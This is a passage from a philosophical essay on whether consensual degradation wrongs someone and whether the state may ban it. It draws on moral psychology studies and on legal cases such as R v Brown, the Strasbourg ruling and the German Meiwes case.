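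The utilitarian can reply to the charge that her explanation is derivative. If people have absorbed a rule against degradation, they won't think about the eighty others when they hear about Ruth. They will feel directly that the man did something terrible to her, because that feeling makes people keep the rule. So the utilitarian expects us to have the conviction that her opponents cite against her. The reply explains why the evening might seem wrong in itself, but it doesn't show that the evening was wrong, and the utilitarian may be content with that.

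### Counting degradation as a bad outcome

A consequentialist who finds this too indirect can give up welfarism and count degradation as bad in itself. This explanation applies to Ruth's case and concerns what happened to her, rather than what might happen to other people who received similar offers. On this view, the evening was wrong if the badness of degrading her outweighed the combined benefit to her and the man.

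This is still very different from a constraint. Suppose a prison governor is about to make five prisoners bark like dogs in front of the others. He tells a guard that he will spare the five if the guard makes a sixth prisoner bark in the same way, though the governor had meant to leave that prisoner alone. Each prisoner who barks will lose 3 points of welfare, and each degradation counts as a further loss of 10.

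| | Prisoners degraded | Welfare lost | Loss from degradation itself | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The guard refuses | 5 | 15 | 50 | 65 |
| The guard agrees | 1 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The consequentialist thinks the guard should degrade the sixth prisoner. She can't avoid this conclusion by giving degradation more weight, because that strengthens the case for it. If each degradation counts for 1,000 points instead of 10, the guard causes a loss of 1,003 by agreeing and allows a loss of 5,015 by refusing. A believer in constraints says the guard must refuse, at least when only five people are at stake, and that the governor is to blame for what happens next.

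For the same reason, a consequentialist would say that the rich man could make up for Ruth's evening by paying to rescue somebody else from similar treatment. The degradation he prevented would offset the one he caused, so he would be free to enjoy the evening. A believer in constraints thinks that paying for the rescue doesn't make it permissible to degrade Ruth.

Consequentialists find the constraint puzzling. If degradation is so terrible, it seems perverse to allow five cases to avoid one. Kriegel suggests a reply when he argues that respect for persons mainly consists in holding back. In his example, a man wants music lessons for his son and could manipulate his mother-in-law into paying for them, but deliberately doesn't, although he gains nothing by holding back. Similarly, someone who respects the sixth prisoner won't use him, however much good it would do the others. This explains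 the guard's refusal. But Kriegel is describing a refusal to use people for ends that aren't their own. Ruth's evening served her own end as well as the man's, so it is less clear that respect for her required him to hold back.

Suppose next that the sixth prisoner overhears the conversation and volunteers to bark so that the other five won't have to. Most of us would admire him, and few would say the guard wrongs him by accepting. If his consent removes the constraint, perhaps Ruth's does too. A defender of dignity can answer that the guard and the volunteer understand each other and neither thinks the volunteer belongs on all fours, whereas the rich man sincerely thought Ruth did. This answer is fair, but it makes the wrong depend on the man's contempt rather than on what he had her do.

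### Is there any wrong left to explain?

The welfarist can reply more aggressively that her opponents built the test case by removing the suffering, the pressure, the regret and the audience from an ordinary case of degradation, and now complain that she can't explain what is wrong with what is left. She thinks this is like taking the poison out of a drink and complaining that chemists can't explain why it is still dangerous. She concludes that if the evening still bothers us once every harm is gone, it bothers us for no good reason.

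Defenders of dignity will say that the man's contempt for Ruth was never removed, and that most people would mention it first if asked what was wrong with the evening. The welfarist answers that we have good reason to fear contempt because it is usually a sign that harm will follow. An employer who despises you, for example, will probably cheat you sooner or later. But the man kept to his terms, so in his case no such harm followed.

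That can't be the only reason contempt matters to us. Suppose you find an old friend's diary after his death and learn that he despised you for thirty years, though he was always kind to you. You would be hurt, even though he can no longer act on his contempt. The welfarist can explain this too if she accepts a desire theory or an objective list. You wanted a real friend and didn't have one, so that part of your life went worse than you had thought. But Ruth never wanted the rich man's good opinion, and the half-year she gained by accepting his contempt was worth far more to her than his respect. To say that he wronged her, a defender of dignity has to hold that he owed her respect she didn't want, even after she had agreed to give it up for a very good price.

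## Are intuitions about consensual degradation trustworthy?

Many people who hear about Ruth's evening will feel that the rich man wronged her, even if they can't say how. Defenders of dignity can treat this feeling as evidence, just as most of us treat our horror at torture as evidence that torture is wrong. A welfarist can answer with a debunking argument, which explains why people believe something in a way that removes the reason to trust them about it. If a friend tells you that a restaurant is dirty, and you learn that she confused it with the one next door, you no longer have any reason to avoid it on her account. The argument about Ruth goes like this:

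1. People condemn degradation because it usually harms someone.
2. When they think about a case like Ruth's, they can't fully imagine the harm away.
3. They would therefore condemn the man whether or not degradation is wrong apart from its harms.
4. A verdict that people would reach either way is no evidence for either view.
5. The common verdict on Ruth's case is therefore no evidence that degradation is wrong in itself.

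This doesn't show that the man did nothing wrong, since it only removes one reason for thinking he did. The third premise is also rather strong. Suppose you think there is an even chance that degradation is wrong in itself. Suppose also that 80 per cent of people would condemn the man if it is, and 70 per cent would still condemn him out of habit if it isn't. Hearing one person condemn him should then raise your confidence that degradation is wrong in itself from 50 per cent to about 53, so the condemnation is weak evidence. Hearing a hundred more people agree might not add much, because they may all have the same habit.

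The second premise could be true either because people don't believe that Ruth was unharmed or because they believe it but react as if she had been harmed. Psychologists have studied both possibilities, though mostly with stories about flags, pets and incest.

### Offensive acts that hurt nobody

For *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993), the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Silvia Koller and Maria Dias interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife and Porto Alegre. Half were adults aged 19 to 26 and half were children aged 10 to 12, with equal numbers of richer and poorer people in each city. The interviewees heard stories about private acts that were meant to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. A family eats its dog after a car has killed it. A son breaks his promise to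 his dying mother to visit her grave. A brother and sister secretly kiss on the mouth. The adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

The interviewers asked participants whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother them, whether someone should stop or punish it, and whether it would be all right for people in another country to have such a custom. The table gives the adults' average answers, excluding cases in which the participant thought someone was hurt or said the act wouldn't bother them.

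| Adults | Would stop or punish the act | Would condemn it as a foreign custom too |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 65% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 47% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 60% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 41% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 78% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 16% | 10% |

These results count against the first premise, at least as a claim about moral judgement in general. Many people condemned acts that they had just said hurt nobody. In the groups that condemned the acts most, 70 per cent of people's verdicts on foreign customs matched their answers about whether the act bothered them, and 56 per cent matched their answers about whether it hurt anyone. In the most permissive groups, the figures were 55 per cent for bother and 66 per cent for harm.

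However, this is weak evidence for the importance of dignity, because nobody in these stories treats another person as an inferior. The flag story comes closest, since it is about disrespect. In Recife, 63 per cent of the poorer adults wanted someone to stop or punish the woman, while none of the Philadelphia students did. A Kantian should agree with the students, because a flag is not a person, so she can't argue that people are generally reliable when they condemn harmless acts. Few of those interviewed seem to have had dignity in mind either. Haidt and colleagues put remarks about human dignity in the same category as remarks about disgust, sin and the natural order, and the whole category made up only 12 per cent of the adults' reasons. Such reasons were common only in responses to the chicken story.

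### Do people believe that nobody was hurt?

Someone may say that nobody was hurt and still expect trouble later. Haidt later became known for a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In a study of 31 students he published with two colleagues in 2000, most said the siblings had acted wrongly and maintained this even after an interviewer had rebutted their reasons. Haidt called this response "moral dumbfounding".

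Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students simply hadn't believed the story. They ran three small studies of their own:

- They asked 24 students to rate parts of the story from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. The students found it quite believable that the pair would keep their secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unaffected (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for them or those close to them (20).
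- They interviewed 28 other students, of whom 21 disapproved. An interviewer stressed to 19 of these that no harm had occurred or would occur, and none changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong. Yet all 21 also said that they couldn't believe there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most of those questioned explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed.
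- They surveyed 53 students over several weeks. Only 14 both believed that the act was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless condemned it. In interviews, one of these withdrew her verdict, one gave up the principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student who was really dumbfounded.

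This is good evidence for the second premise, because it suggests that people don't accept a happy ending just because a philosopher stipulates it. Someone who assumes that Ruth will later feel ashamed is judging a different case. But Ruth's story is easier to believe than Julie and Mark's. Julie and Mark will still be siblings afterwards, whereas Ruth need never see the man again, and most of us know somebody who did an unpleasant job for the money and never thought about it again. And if you believe that Ruth was better off but still condemn the man, disbelief in the happy ending can't explain your verdict.

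Habit might still distort our intuitions about consensual degradation. Royzman and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which psychologists gave people invented evidence about whether risk-takers make better firefighters, then told them the evidence was worthless. The participants' judgements hardly changed. Our association of contempt with cruelty may be just as hard to undo, which was also the worry about the happy slave.

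In the third study, 42 per cent of the students thought that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. When the researchers asked why, about 71 per cent of the reasons these students gave were about bad consequences for people in general. This roughly fits the view of a welfarist who believes in useful rules, though students may also cite consequences because they are the easiest reasons to put into words.

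### Does the harm or the wrong come first?

The debunking argument assumes that people condemn an act because they see harm in it, but they might condemn it first and see the harm afterwards. Royzman and colleagues report that Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and Adrian Ward found in 2014 that people who hear about supposedly harmless wrongs, such as defiling a corpse, quickly and automatically infer that somebody has been harmed. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2017), Schein and Gray think that an act seems more immoral the more harmful it looks, and that once it seems immoral, people look for a victim. They call this the "dyadic loop", and they deny that people intuitively recognise any wrongs as harmless.

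In three further studies, reported in *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link*, Schein, Ritter and Gray found that disgusting acts seem immoral largely to the extent that they seem harmful. In many cases, disgust no longer predicted condemnation at all once they controlled for perceived harm. The debunker will welcome this result, but we would also expect it if people saw harm in these acts because they had already condemned them.

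If people condemn the rich man because they think he harmed Ruth, the debunker is right about where their verdict comes from. If they think he harmed her because they have already condemned him, their verdict must have some other source, and the first premise is doubtful. In either case, we can't infer whether he wronged her. A juror who decides that a defendant is guilty and only then finds his alibi unconvincing has reasoned badly, but the defendant may still be guilty.

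Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) discuss a different source of these intuitions. People may recoil from the action itself rather than from the victim's suffering. The paper begins with a shipwrecked captain who cut an unconscious cabin boy's throat with a penknife. A reader might shudder at the knife even if she thought the boy felt nothing. Perhaps we similarly recoil from the sight of a grown woman eating from a bowl on the floor.

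We can test this idea by changing one detail. Suppose the man is a film director who greatly admires Ruth, and he pays her the same sum to crawl, eat from the bowl and come when he whistles while he works out a scene. She makes the same movements and gains just as much, but most people would probably find nothing wrong with it. If so, they object to the original evening because of the man's contempt, not because of the crawling or a general suspicion of odd bargains. The debunker can still say that contempt alarms us only because it is usually dangerous, but must then admit that people are reacting to contempt, which is what defenders of dignity say is wrong.

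### Bargains that other people want to stop

Economists call a transaction repugnant if the parties are willing but outsiders want to prevent it, so Ruth's bargain would be a good example. In *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?*, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021) asked 1,554 people about such trades, including sales of kidneys, exemptions from jury duty and permits to have children. According to a 2020 version of the paper, people judged 51 transactions on 21 characteristics, which could be reduced to five broader ones: moral outrage, need for regulation, exploitation, unknown risk and "incommensurability".

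Exploitation and risk are familiar welfarist worries. Incommensurability is roughly the idea that some things can't be measured in money, which is close to what Frydman and Kant said about dignity. So people's objections to these trades don't seem to be only about harm. But people also find some trades repugnant even though they degrade nobody. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where the research was done, British respondents found trading carbon emissions highly repugnant. If people can feel that way about a carbon permit, their repugnance at Ruth's bargain is not a very reliable sign that someone has been degraded.

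Hild and Schmidhäuser found that when the parties are unequal, people oppose a voluntary trade more if the price is low. They attribute this to concern about exploitation. We should therefore expect people to mind Ruth's evening less at £20,000 than at £20. On Frydman's view, paying a person more doesn't make it any better to degrade them, so this part of ordinary opposition is not about dignity as he understood it. Any opposition that remained at £20,000 would be more relevant to a defence of dignity.

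People may also judge a trade differently when they are offered it themselves. Erkut and Kübler raise this question in *Repugnant Transactions* about a former German health minister who opposed commercial surrogacy and then became a father through a surrogate abroad. Many readers who condemn the rich man might take his money. That might make them less confident that Ruth has a complaint, but it wouldn't show that they were wrong to condemn him, since £20,000 is a strong incentive to think well of someone.

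Nobody seems to have run the most helpful experiment, which would vary Ruth's consent, her gain and the man's contempt separately, and ask readers each time whether they believed the story. If the debunker is right, readers who really believed that Ruth gained should mostly stop condemning the man. If they still condemned him, but only in the versions with contempt, the debunker's first premise would look much weaker.

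### What people call a violation of dignity

We can also ask people about their own lives. For *A taxonomy of dignity* (2009), Nora Jacobson analysed 64 interviews, mostly from Toronto, with people such as the homeless and the mentally ill, those who care for them, and human rights workers. She sorted what they described into 24 kinds of dignity violation, from rudeness to assault. Several fit Ruth's evening, including contempt, which Jacobson defines as treating someone as though they have no value. "Abjection", or forcing people to humble themselves by compromising beliefs they hold dear, doesn't fit, because nobody forced Ruth to do that.

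The interviews support the debunker's claim that degradation and harm usually go together. People spoke of a "dwindling spiral" in which they felt worthless, withdrew from others and stopped asking for help. Violations were more likely when the victim was poor, sick or ashamed and the other person had more power. But Jacobson sought out people prone to such treatment and asked them what they remembered, so she was unlikely to hear about harmless degradation. The interviewees also complained about how others had treated them, not only about how they felt afterwards.

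The preprint *Distinguishing dignity* reports a more controlled study. Its 277 participants read about people who made offensive remarks, and rated whether each remark was more a violation of dignity or of respect. They leaned towards dignity when the remark was about something the victim couldn't change, or something society stigmatises. For both effects, the results were over 100 times more probable if the effect was real than if it wasn't. This fits Wackenheim's case well, since dwarfism is both permanent and stigmatised. It fits Ruth's less well, because the man despises her for no particular trait. But the participants were classifying offences, and none of the victims they read about had agreed to be insulted for a fee.

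### Would the same argument undermine welfarism?

Welfarists rely on intuitions too. They find it obvious that a bargain can't wrong anyone if both parties want it and both gain, but a critic could debunk that intuition in the same way. We approve of mutually beneficial bargains because nearly all the ones we know, like buying bread, involve no contempt. When we think about Ruth's bargain, we may carry over that approval without properly imagining what it is like for someone to tell you sincerely that you belong on the floor. If so, the intuition that she has nothing to complain about is no better as evidence than the opposite intuition.

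In the interviews in Brazil and Philadelphia, the people who most consistently thought that harmless acts were nobody else's business were students at an expensive American university. Most academic philosophers have more in common with them than with the poorer adults in Recife, who came from a night-school class. If we distrust the poorer adults' intuitions because of their upbringing, we should ask why we trust those of the university students.

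The welfarist can reply that some of her intuitions are much more widely shared. Haidt and colleagues also told a story about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him. In all twelve groups, the most common response was that someone should stop or punish her and that what she did would be wrong anywhere. This agreement is a good reason to trust the intuition that hurting people is wrong. But defenders of dignity share that intuition. Welfarism also says that nothing ultimately matters except how people's lives go, and the groups disagreed sharply about that.

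A general rule against trusting our reactions to unusual cases would undermine even more of our judgements. It would cast doubt on Nozick's experience machine and on verdicts about victims who never find out, but also on Hare's view of his imaginary slave island and on the thought that the surgeon should obviously save five lives if only the numbers matter. It seems more reasonable to give all such reactions a little weight and to rely more on comparisons where only one thing changes. When a respectful director replaces the contemptuous rich man, most of the unease about Ruth's evening goes away, although her consent and her gain stay the same. Welfarists need to explain that difference. But we can feel uneasy about the rich man's contempt without thinking that Ruth, who accepted it for £20,000, has a claim against him.

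## If consensual degradation is wrong, may the state forbid it?

Even if the rich man wronged Ruth, it doesn't follow that the police should have stopped him. Someone who drops an old friend because she has become poor wrongs her, but nobody wants to send him to prison for it. The criminal law uses force and public blame, and it sometimes punishes the wrong people. Anyone who wants to ban something therefore has to show that the state is entitled to use these means and that they would do more good than harm. That would be hard to show in Ruth's case, since she would be the only witness and would probably testify for the defence.

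### Harm, grievances and disrespect

Under Mill's harm principle, the best-known limit on the criminal law, the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. The principle therefore protects Ruth's freedom to accept the offer. It also seems to protect the man, since Ruth consented and gained on balance.

In *Harm to Self* and three companion volumes, Feinberg developed this idea into a detailed theory of what the state may punish. He allowed laws against harming people and against seriously offending unwilling witnesses. By "harm" he meant a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them, and he thought we don't wrong people by doing what they have validly agreed to. He accepted that an act can be evil even if it harms and offends nobody, but he thought an evil that gives nobody a grievance is hardly ever a good enough reason for a criminal law. He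 could therefore find the man's contempt appalling and still oppose punishing him for it.

Someone who believes that some rights cannot be waived will answer that Ruth has a grievance, whether or not she wants to press it. Feinberg would still ask which of her interests the man set back, and it is hard to name one that matters more than her six months of leave.

Dan-Cohen thinks we should replace the harm principle. He begins with two articles by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish. In one, Kadish objected to laws against gambling and unusual consensual sex because they merely enforce a moral code. In the other, he objected to criminal penalties for breaking economic regulations because the offenders may not be morally to blame. Dan-Cohen finds both articles compelling but hard to reconcile. If crime is essentially about moral blame, it seems odd to complain that gambling laws enforce morality,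 and if it is about harm, we shouldn't object to punishing harmful business practices. He also cites Bernard Harcourt's complaint that the harm principle no longer excludes much, because people who disapprove of something like pornography can nearly always claim that it does harm. Harcourt may be right about how people use the principle, but we could respond by demanding better evidence of harm.

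Dan-Cohen tentatively proposes that the criminal law should instead defend the equal moral worth of every human being, and that every crime should be an act that disrespects someone's worth. This would explain why consent didn't excuse the husband in New Jersey who beat his wife. But disrespect is much more common than crime. A snob who tells a waiter that he belongs to a lower class of person explicitly denies the waiter's equal worth, and the waiter hasn't even agreed to it. Dan-Cohen could reply that disrespect only makes an act eligible for punishment, and that the state should punish only serious cases. We would then need to know what makes disrespect serious. If it has to involve violence or the loss of control over one's body, Ruth's evening doesn't qualify.

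### *R v Brown*

Judges have mostly dealt with this problem in cases about consensual injury. In 1987, English police investigating another matter found videotapes of a group of gay men beating, branding and wounding one another for sexual pleasure. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Laskey, Jaggard and Brown v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the men had done this in private for ten years, with a code word for stopping, and none of them had needed medical treatment or complained to the police.

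The men pleaded guilty to assault after the trial judge ruled that consent was no defence. The Court of Appeal upheld their convictions but shortened their sentences because the men hadn't realised they were breaking the law. It cut Roland Jaggard's sentence from three years to six months. They appealed to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, and lost by three votes to two.

Under the House of Lords' decision in *R v. Brown* (1993), consent defeats a charge of assault if nobody is injured. It normally does not if someone deliberately causes actual bodily harm, which includes any injury that is more than "transient and trifling". Judges had already made exceptions for surgery, tattooing, ear-piercing and boxing, among other things, and the Lords had to decide whether to add sadomasochism.

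Lord Templeman, who was in the majority, gave several reasons against doing so. He thought the violence was "unpredictably dangerous", that wounds could become infected, and that men who were drunk or drugged might go too far. He doubted that all the consent was valid, since some of those injured were young and had been given drink and drugs. But he also objected to the "degradation of victims", and thought that pleasure in inflicting pain was evil.

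The men had committed an offence only because they caused injuries. But injury can't explain why the Lords refused to make an exception, because boxers also injure each other, often more severely. Lord Templeman distinguished violence that is incidental to some other purpose from violence inflicted "for the indulgence of cruelty". His disapproval of cruelty and degradation therefore seems to have influenced which injuries the law lets people consent to, although degradation without injury would not have been an assault.

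Strangely, this means the men in *Brown* may have gone to prison without degrading anyone, if sadomasochists often treat each other as equals within a kind of game. The law of assault would not have applied to the rich man, who sincerely despised Ruth but didn't injure her.

Lord Jauncey, also in the majority, relied more on danger. He thought it was lucky that nobody had been seriously injured, and pointed out that other people might copy the men less carefully. A welfarist can accept this argument if the facts support it. Lord Mustill, dissenting, did not think they did. He was not convinced that the risk of infection or the danger of things getting out of hand was a good reason to treat these acts as crimes, and he thought the case was about private sexual relations, not violence. Lord Slynn thought adults could consent to private acts that caused no serious injury, and that only Parliament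 should change this.

### Strasbourg and the present law

Three of the men complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the convictions violated their right to respect for private life. The British government defended the convictions on health grounds, but also argued that a state may ban torture, even between consenting partners, because it undermines the respect that people owe one another. This second argument is very close to Dan-Cohen's principle.

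In 1997 the court unanimously found for the government, but only on grounds of health. It said it did not need to decide whether protecting morals would also have justified the convictions, and added that it was not denying states the right to deter such acts on moral grounds. So the judgment allows for the dignity argument without endorsing it. Judge Louis-Edmond Pettiti went further in a separate opinion. He thought that states should be able to punish "demeaning" sexual abuse even if it causes no physical harm, and that the right to private life protects a person's dignity and not "his baseness".

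The applicants had compared their case with that of a Mr Wilson, who used a hot knife to brand his initials on his wife's buttocks at her suggestion. The Court of Appeal overturned his conviction in 1996 because nobody had shown that the branding was more dangerous or painful than tattooing. The Strasbourg judges replied that Wilson's case was much less serious, and they found no evidence of bias against gay men. They may be right, but the appeal judges also said that what a husband and wife agree to do at home is not a matter for the criminal courts, and it is hard to see why marriage should make an injury less dangerous.

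Parliament has since put part of the rule in *Brown* into statute. The High Court of Justiciary's *Note of Appeal by Sean Kirkup against HMA* (2025), from a Scottish case, cites sections 70 and 71 of the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 for the position in England and Wales. Under section 71, a person's consent to harm for sexual gratification is no defence to a charge of causing them actual bodily harm or worse. Section 70 makes strangling someone a crime, but allows a defence of consent unless the accused intentionally or recklessly causes serious harm. Neither section makes degradation itself an offence.

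Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in BGH (2004) that consensual sadomasochism isn't contrary to good morals as such, even if it causes injury, but that people can't validly consent to injuries that endanger their lives. This rule is easier to defend on welfare grounds than the English one because it depends on how dangerous the act is, not on whether a judge finds it degrading.

### The man who agreed to die

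Armin Meiwes, a German, had fantasised since his youth about killing and eating a man. In February 2001 he met a man online, called B. in the judgments, who longed to have his penis cut off and was willing to die afterwards. B. came to his house on 9 March, changed his mind and had Meiwes drive him to the station, but then decided to go back. Meiwes cut off his penis. B. forbade him to call a doctor and asked to be stabbed once he was unconscious. Meiwes did so early the next morning, filmed himself cutting up the body, and later ate some of it.

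A court in Kassel convicted him of manslaughter and sentenced him to eight and a half years. In BGH (2005) the Federal Court of Justice ordered a new trial, and in 2006 a Frankfurt court convicted him of murder and gave him a life sentence. BVerfG (2008), a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court, recounts the full history of the case and rejects his final complaint.

German law punishes killing much more lightly if the victim's earnest request is what moves the killer to act. The judges held that Meiwes did not qualify, because he had been looking for someone to kill for his own purposes, and B. went along with it to get the amputation. Meiwes did care about consent, and he later let other men who visited him go as soon as they asked, even when they were already hanging by their feet. But the judges thought B.'s consent was a condition of the killing, not what moved Meiwes to kill.

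We can explain why the state may punish Meiwes without appealing to dignity. We can object to the killing because B. lost his life, and we can doubt his consent because the Kassel court found that B.'s mental disorder had kept him from fully understanding what he was agreeing to.

Dignity was relevant to a different part of the case. In Germany, killing someone in order to commit another crime is murder, and the other crime here was abusing a corpse. The Federal Court of Justice held that slaughtering a human being in front of a camera violates the dignity of humans as a species, and that B.'s agreement could not excuse this because the law also protects the public's reverence for the dead. The Frankfurt judges added that eating a person puts him on a level with livestock. Their argument resembles the objection to bestialization, but since B. had agreed to it all, the complaint belongs to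 the public or to humanity rather than to him.

The Frankfurt judges did give the victim's consent some weight. Because of it, they did not find that Meiwes had acted from base motives or that his guilt was especially grave, a finding that would have made it harder for him to get parole. BGH (2018), a judgment on a similar killing near Dresden, is stricter. It holds that a victim's agreement normally doesn't make murder less serious, because the law protects life absolutely.

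In *Dignity, Rights, and the Role of Consent in German Criminal Law*, Kapsaski (2017) uses the case to argue that dignity should rest on each person's own right not to suffer severe humiliation, rather than being just an objective value that overrides people's choices. On her view, a person can't waive that right by consenting. This improves on talk about the species because it makes clear whose right the offender violates. But Ruth wasn't humiliated, so a prosecutor could hardly rely on this right to convict the rich man.

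### Weighing consent against dignity

Bergelson (2008), in *Consent To Harm*, proposes a general rule for people who injure or kill someone with consent. The consent must be rational and voluntary. To escape conviction altogether, the defendant must also meet two further conditions:

- He must have acted for benevolent reasons.
- The act must have done more good than harm overall, where harm includes damage to the other person's welfare interests and to their dignity.

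If the consent was valid but either condition fails, the defendant has only a partial defence, which reduces his guilt but doesn't remove it. This seems a sensible compromise between ignoring consent and letting it excuse everything. A surgeon who removes a tumour gets a full defence. Meiwes gets at most a partial defence, because he killed for his own pleasure and the harm was enormous, and he may not get even that if B.'s consent wasn't rational.

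The men in *Brown* are a harder case for Bergelson's test. If they gave each other pleasure and did little lasting damage, they might have a full defence. But a judge who shared Lord Templeman's view could count the degradation as a great harm and convict them. The test has the advantage of making judges weigh dignity openly, but it doesn't specify how much weight they should give it.

The rule is about physical harm, so it wouldn't apply to Ruth's evening. If we extended it to cover the evening, the man would probably fail the test of benevolence even if Ruth's gain outweighed the damage to her dignity. He would then be partly guilty of an act that left her better off and she would happily repeat. Bad motives may be a good reason to think less of someone, but we don't usually punish people for them when the act does more good than harm. For example, a dentist who secretly enjoys hurting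 his patients may be in the wrong job, but he commits no crime if he fills their teeth properly.

In *The Moral Limits of Consent as a Defense in the Criminal Law*, Baker (2009) is less willing to weigh dignity against other things. He thinks personal autonomy lets people waive many of their rights, but that the state may criminalize certain grave harms regardless of consent because they violate a person's dignity, which he connects with rational autonomy. His view fits the Meiwes case well, since killing a person destroys all their capacities, but it fits Ruth's case poorly because she suffered no grave harm and could still reason throughout. To punish the rich man, the state would need the more ambitious claim that degradation is a crime even when it does no harm.

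### Does a ban respect the person it protects?

The main objection to such a law is that it is itself disrespectful. If officials tell Ruth that she may not accept the offer because crawling is beneath her, they override a careful decision about her own life. Waldron counts treating an adult like a child as one form of degradation, and overriding Ruth's decision comes close to that.

Judges have sometimes gone further and treated the choice itself as a sign of madness. Schumann's *Pain, Please* cites a Californian court that in 1967 thought it common knowledge that nobody of sound mind would willingly let someone injure them badly. Another Californian court relied on the same reasoning in 2015. On this view, a person who consents can never show that she was competent, because her consent is taken as proof that she wasn't. This is a bad argument even about injury, since boxers and soldiers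 knowingly risk worse, and it would be weaker still if applied to an evening on the floor.

Schumann proposes that American law should accept consent as a defence unless legislators have named an exception. Legislators could still make degrading treatment an exception, but they would have to do so explicitly and defend their decision, instead of leaving judges to decide which pleasures are normal.

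Bans also harm the people they restrict. Wackenheim lost a job he wanted. All three men who went to Strasbourg lost their jobs after the publicity, and Jaggard needed extensive psychiatric treatment. Ruining people's lives to defend their dignity would be perverse, unless the ban prevented something worse.

A defender of the ban can reply that it would punish only the man and wouldn't treat Ruth as a fool. This only partly answers the objection, because the state would still be taking away her bargain. Whether that insults her depends on the state's reason. A minimum wage stops people from accepting very low pay, and few of them find this insulting, because it protects other workers from having to accept the same. If the state banned offers like the rich man's because most people who accepted them would be desperate, Ruth could regret losing her leave without feeling that anyone had doubted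 her judgement. But that is a welfarist reason. If the state banned her bargain only to protect her dignity, she could fairly ask why officials understood her dignity better than she did.

Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001), in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*, describe two conceptions of dignity that conflict on this question. Under "dignity as empowerment", dignity is the basis of human rights and is closely tied to people's control over their own lives. Under "dignity as constraint", it is a source of duties that can limit what people may choose, even for themselves. Wackenheim appealed to the first conception when he said that his dignity lay in having a job, while the Conseil d'État relied on the second.

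Beyleveld and Brownsword mainly favour empowerment, though they think dignity belongs to people as vulnerable agents and not simply as choosers. Their view leaves some room for protecting people whose circumstances make them easy to exploit, but it gives the state little reason to overrule Ruth, who had money, time to think and a way out.

One can still prefer the constraint conception, but it is a difficult basis for criminal law. Brownsword, in *Human dignity, biolaw, and the basis of moral community*, argues that dignity, as currently disputed, gives lawmakers no clear guidance, because it means very different things to utilitarians, human rights theorists and those who treat dignity as the supreme value. Disagreement alone doesn't rule out a law, since people also disagree about taxes. But a state that imprisons someone should be able to give him a better reason than one side's answer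 to an unsettled philosophical question, especially if the supposed victim supports him.

### Responses short of a ban

Dan-Cohen thinks the state shouldn't use criminal blame for everything it wants to prevent. If parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child because of their religion, he thinks they show the child no disrespect, so we should rescue the child without treating the parents as criminals. In Ruth's case, by contrast, the man showed her disrespect but did her no harm, so we might blame him without using force. His friends could tell him that he behaved disgracefully, and an agency could refuse to find him someone else like Ruth, since nobody has to help with an arrangement just because it is legal.

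The state can also withhold its support. A town council could refuse to subsidise dwarf-tossing or rent out a public hall for it, without stopping a private club from putting on a show. Courts could refuse to enforce contracts for degrading treatment, so that no judge would order Ruth back on to the floor or make her pay damages for walking out. But if the whole contract were void, the man could enjoy his evening and then keep his £20,000, and Ruth would have put up with his contempt for nothing. A better rule would bind only the man, letting Ruth leave whenever she liked and sue for the fee if she stayed.

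A more constructive response is to give people other ways of getting what they want. If France had offered Wackenheim another job he liked as much, he might have given up the shows without a ban. If accountants could easily take six months of paid leave, Ruth might have had no use for the rich man's money. With better options, the people most likely to decline are those who would have accepted only out of desperation. Those who still accepted would mostly be people who, like Ruth, were not desperate, and the state would have even less reason to overrule them.
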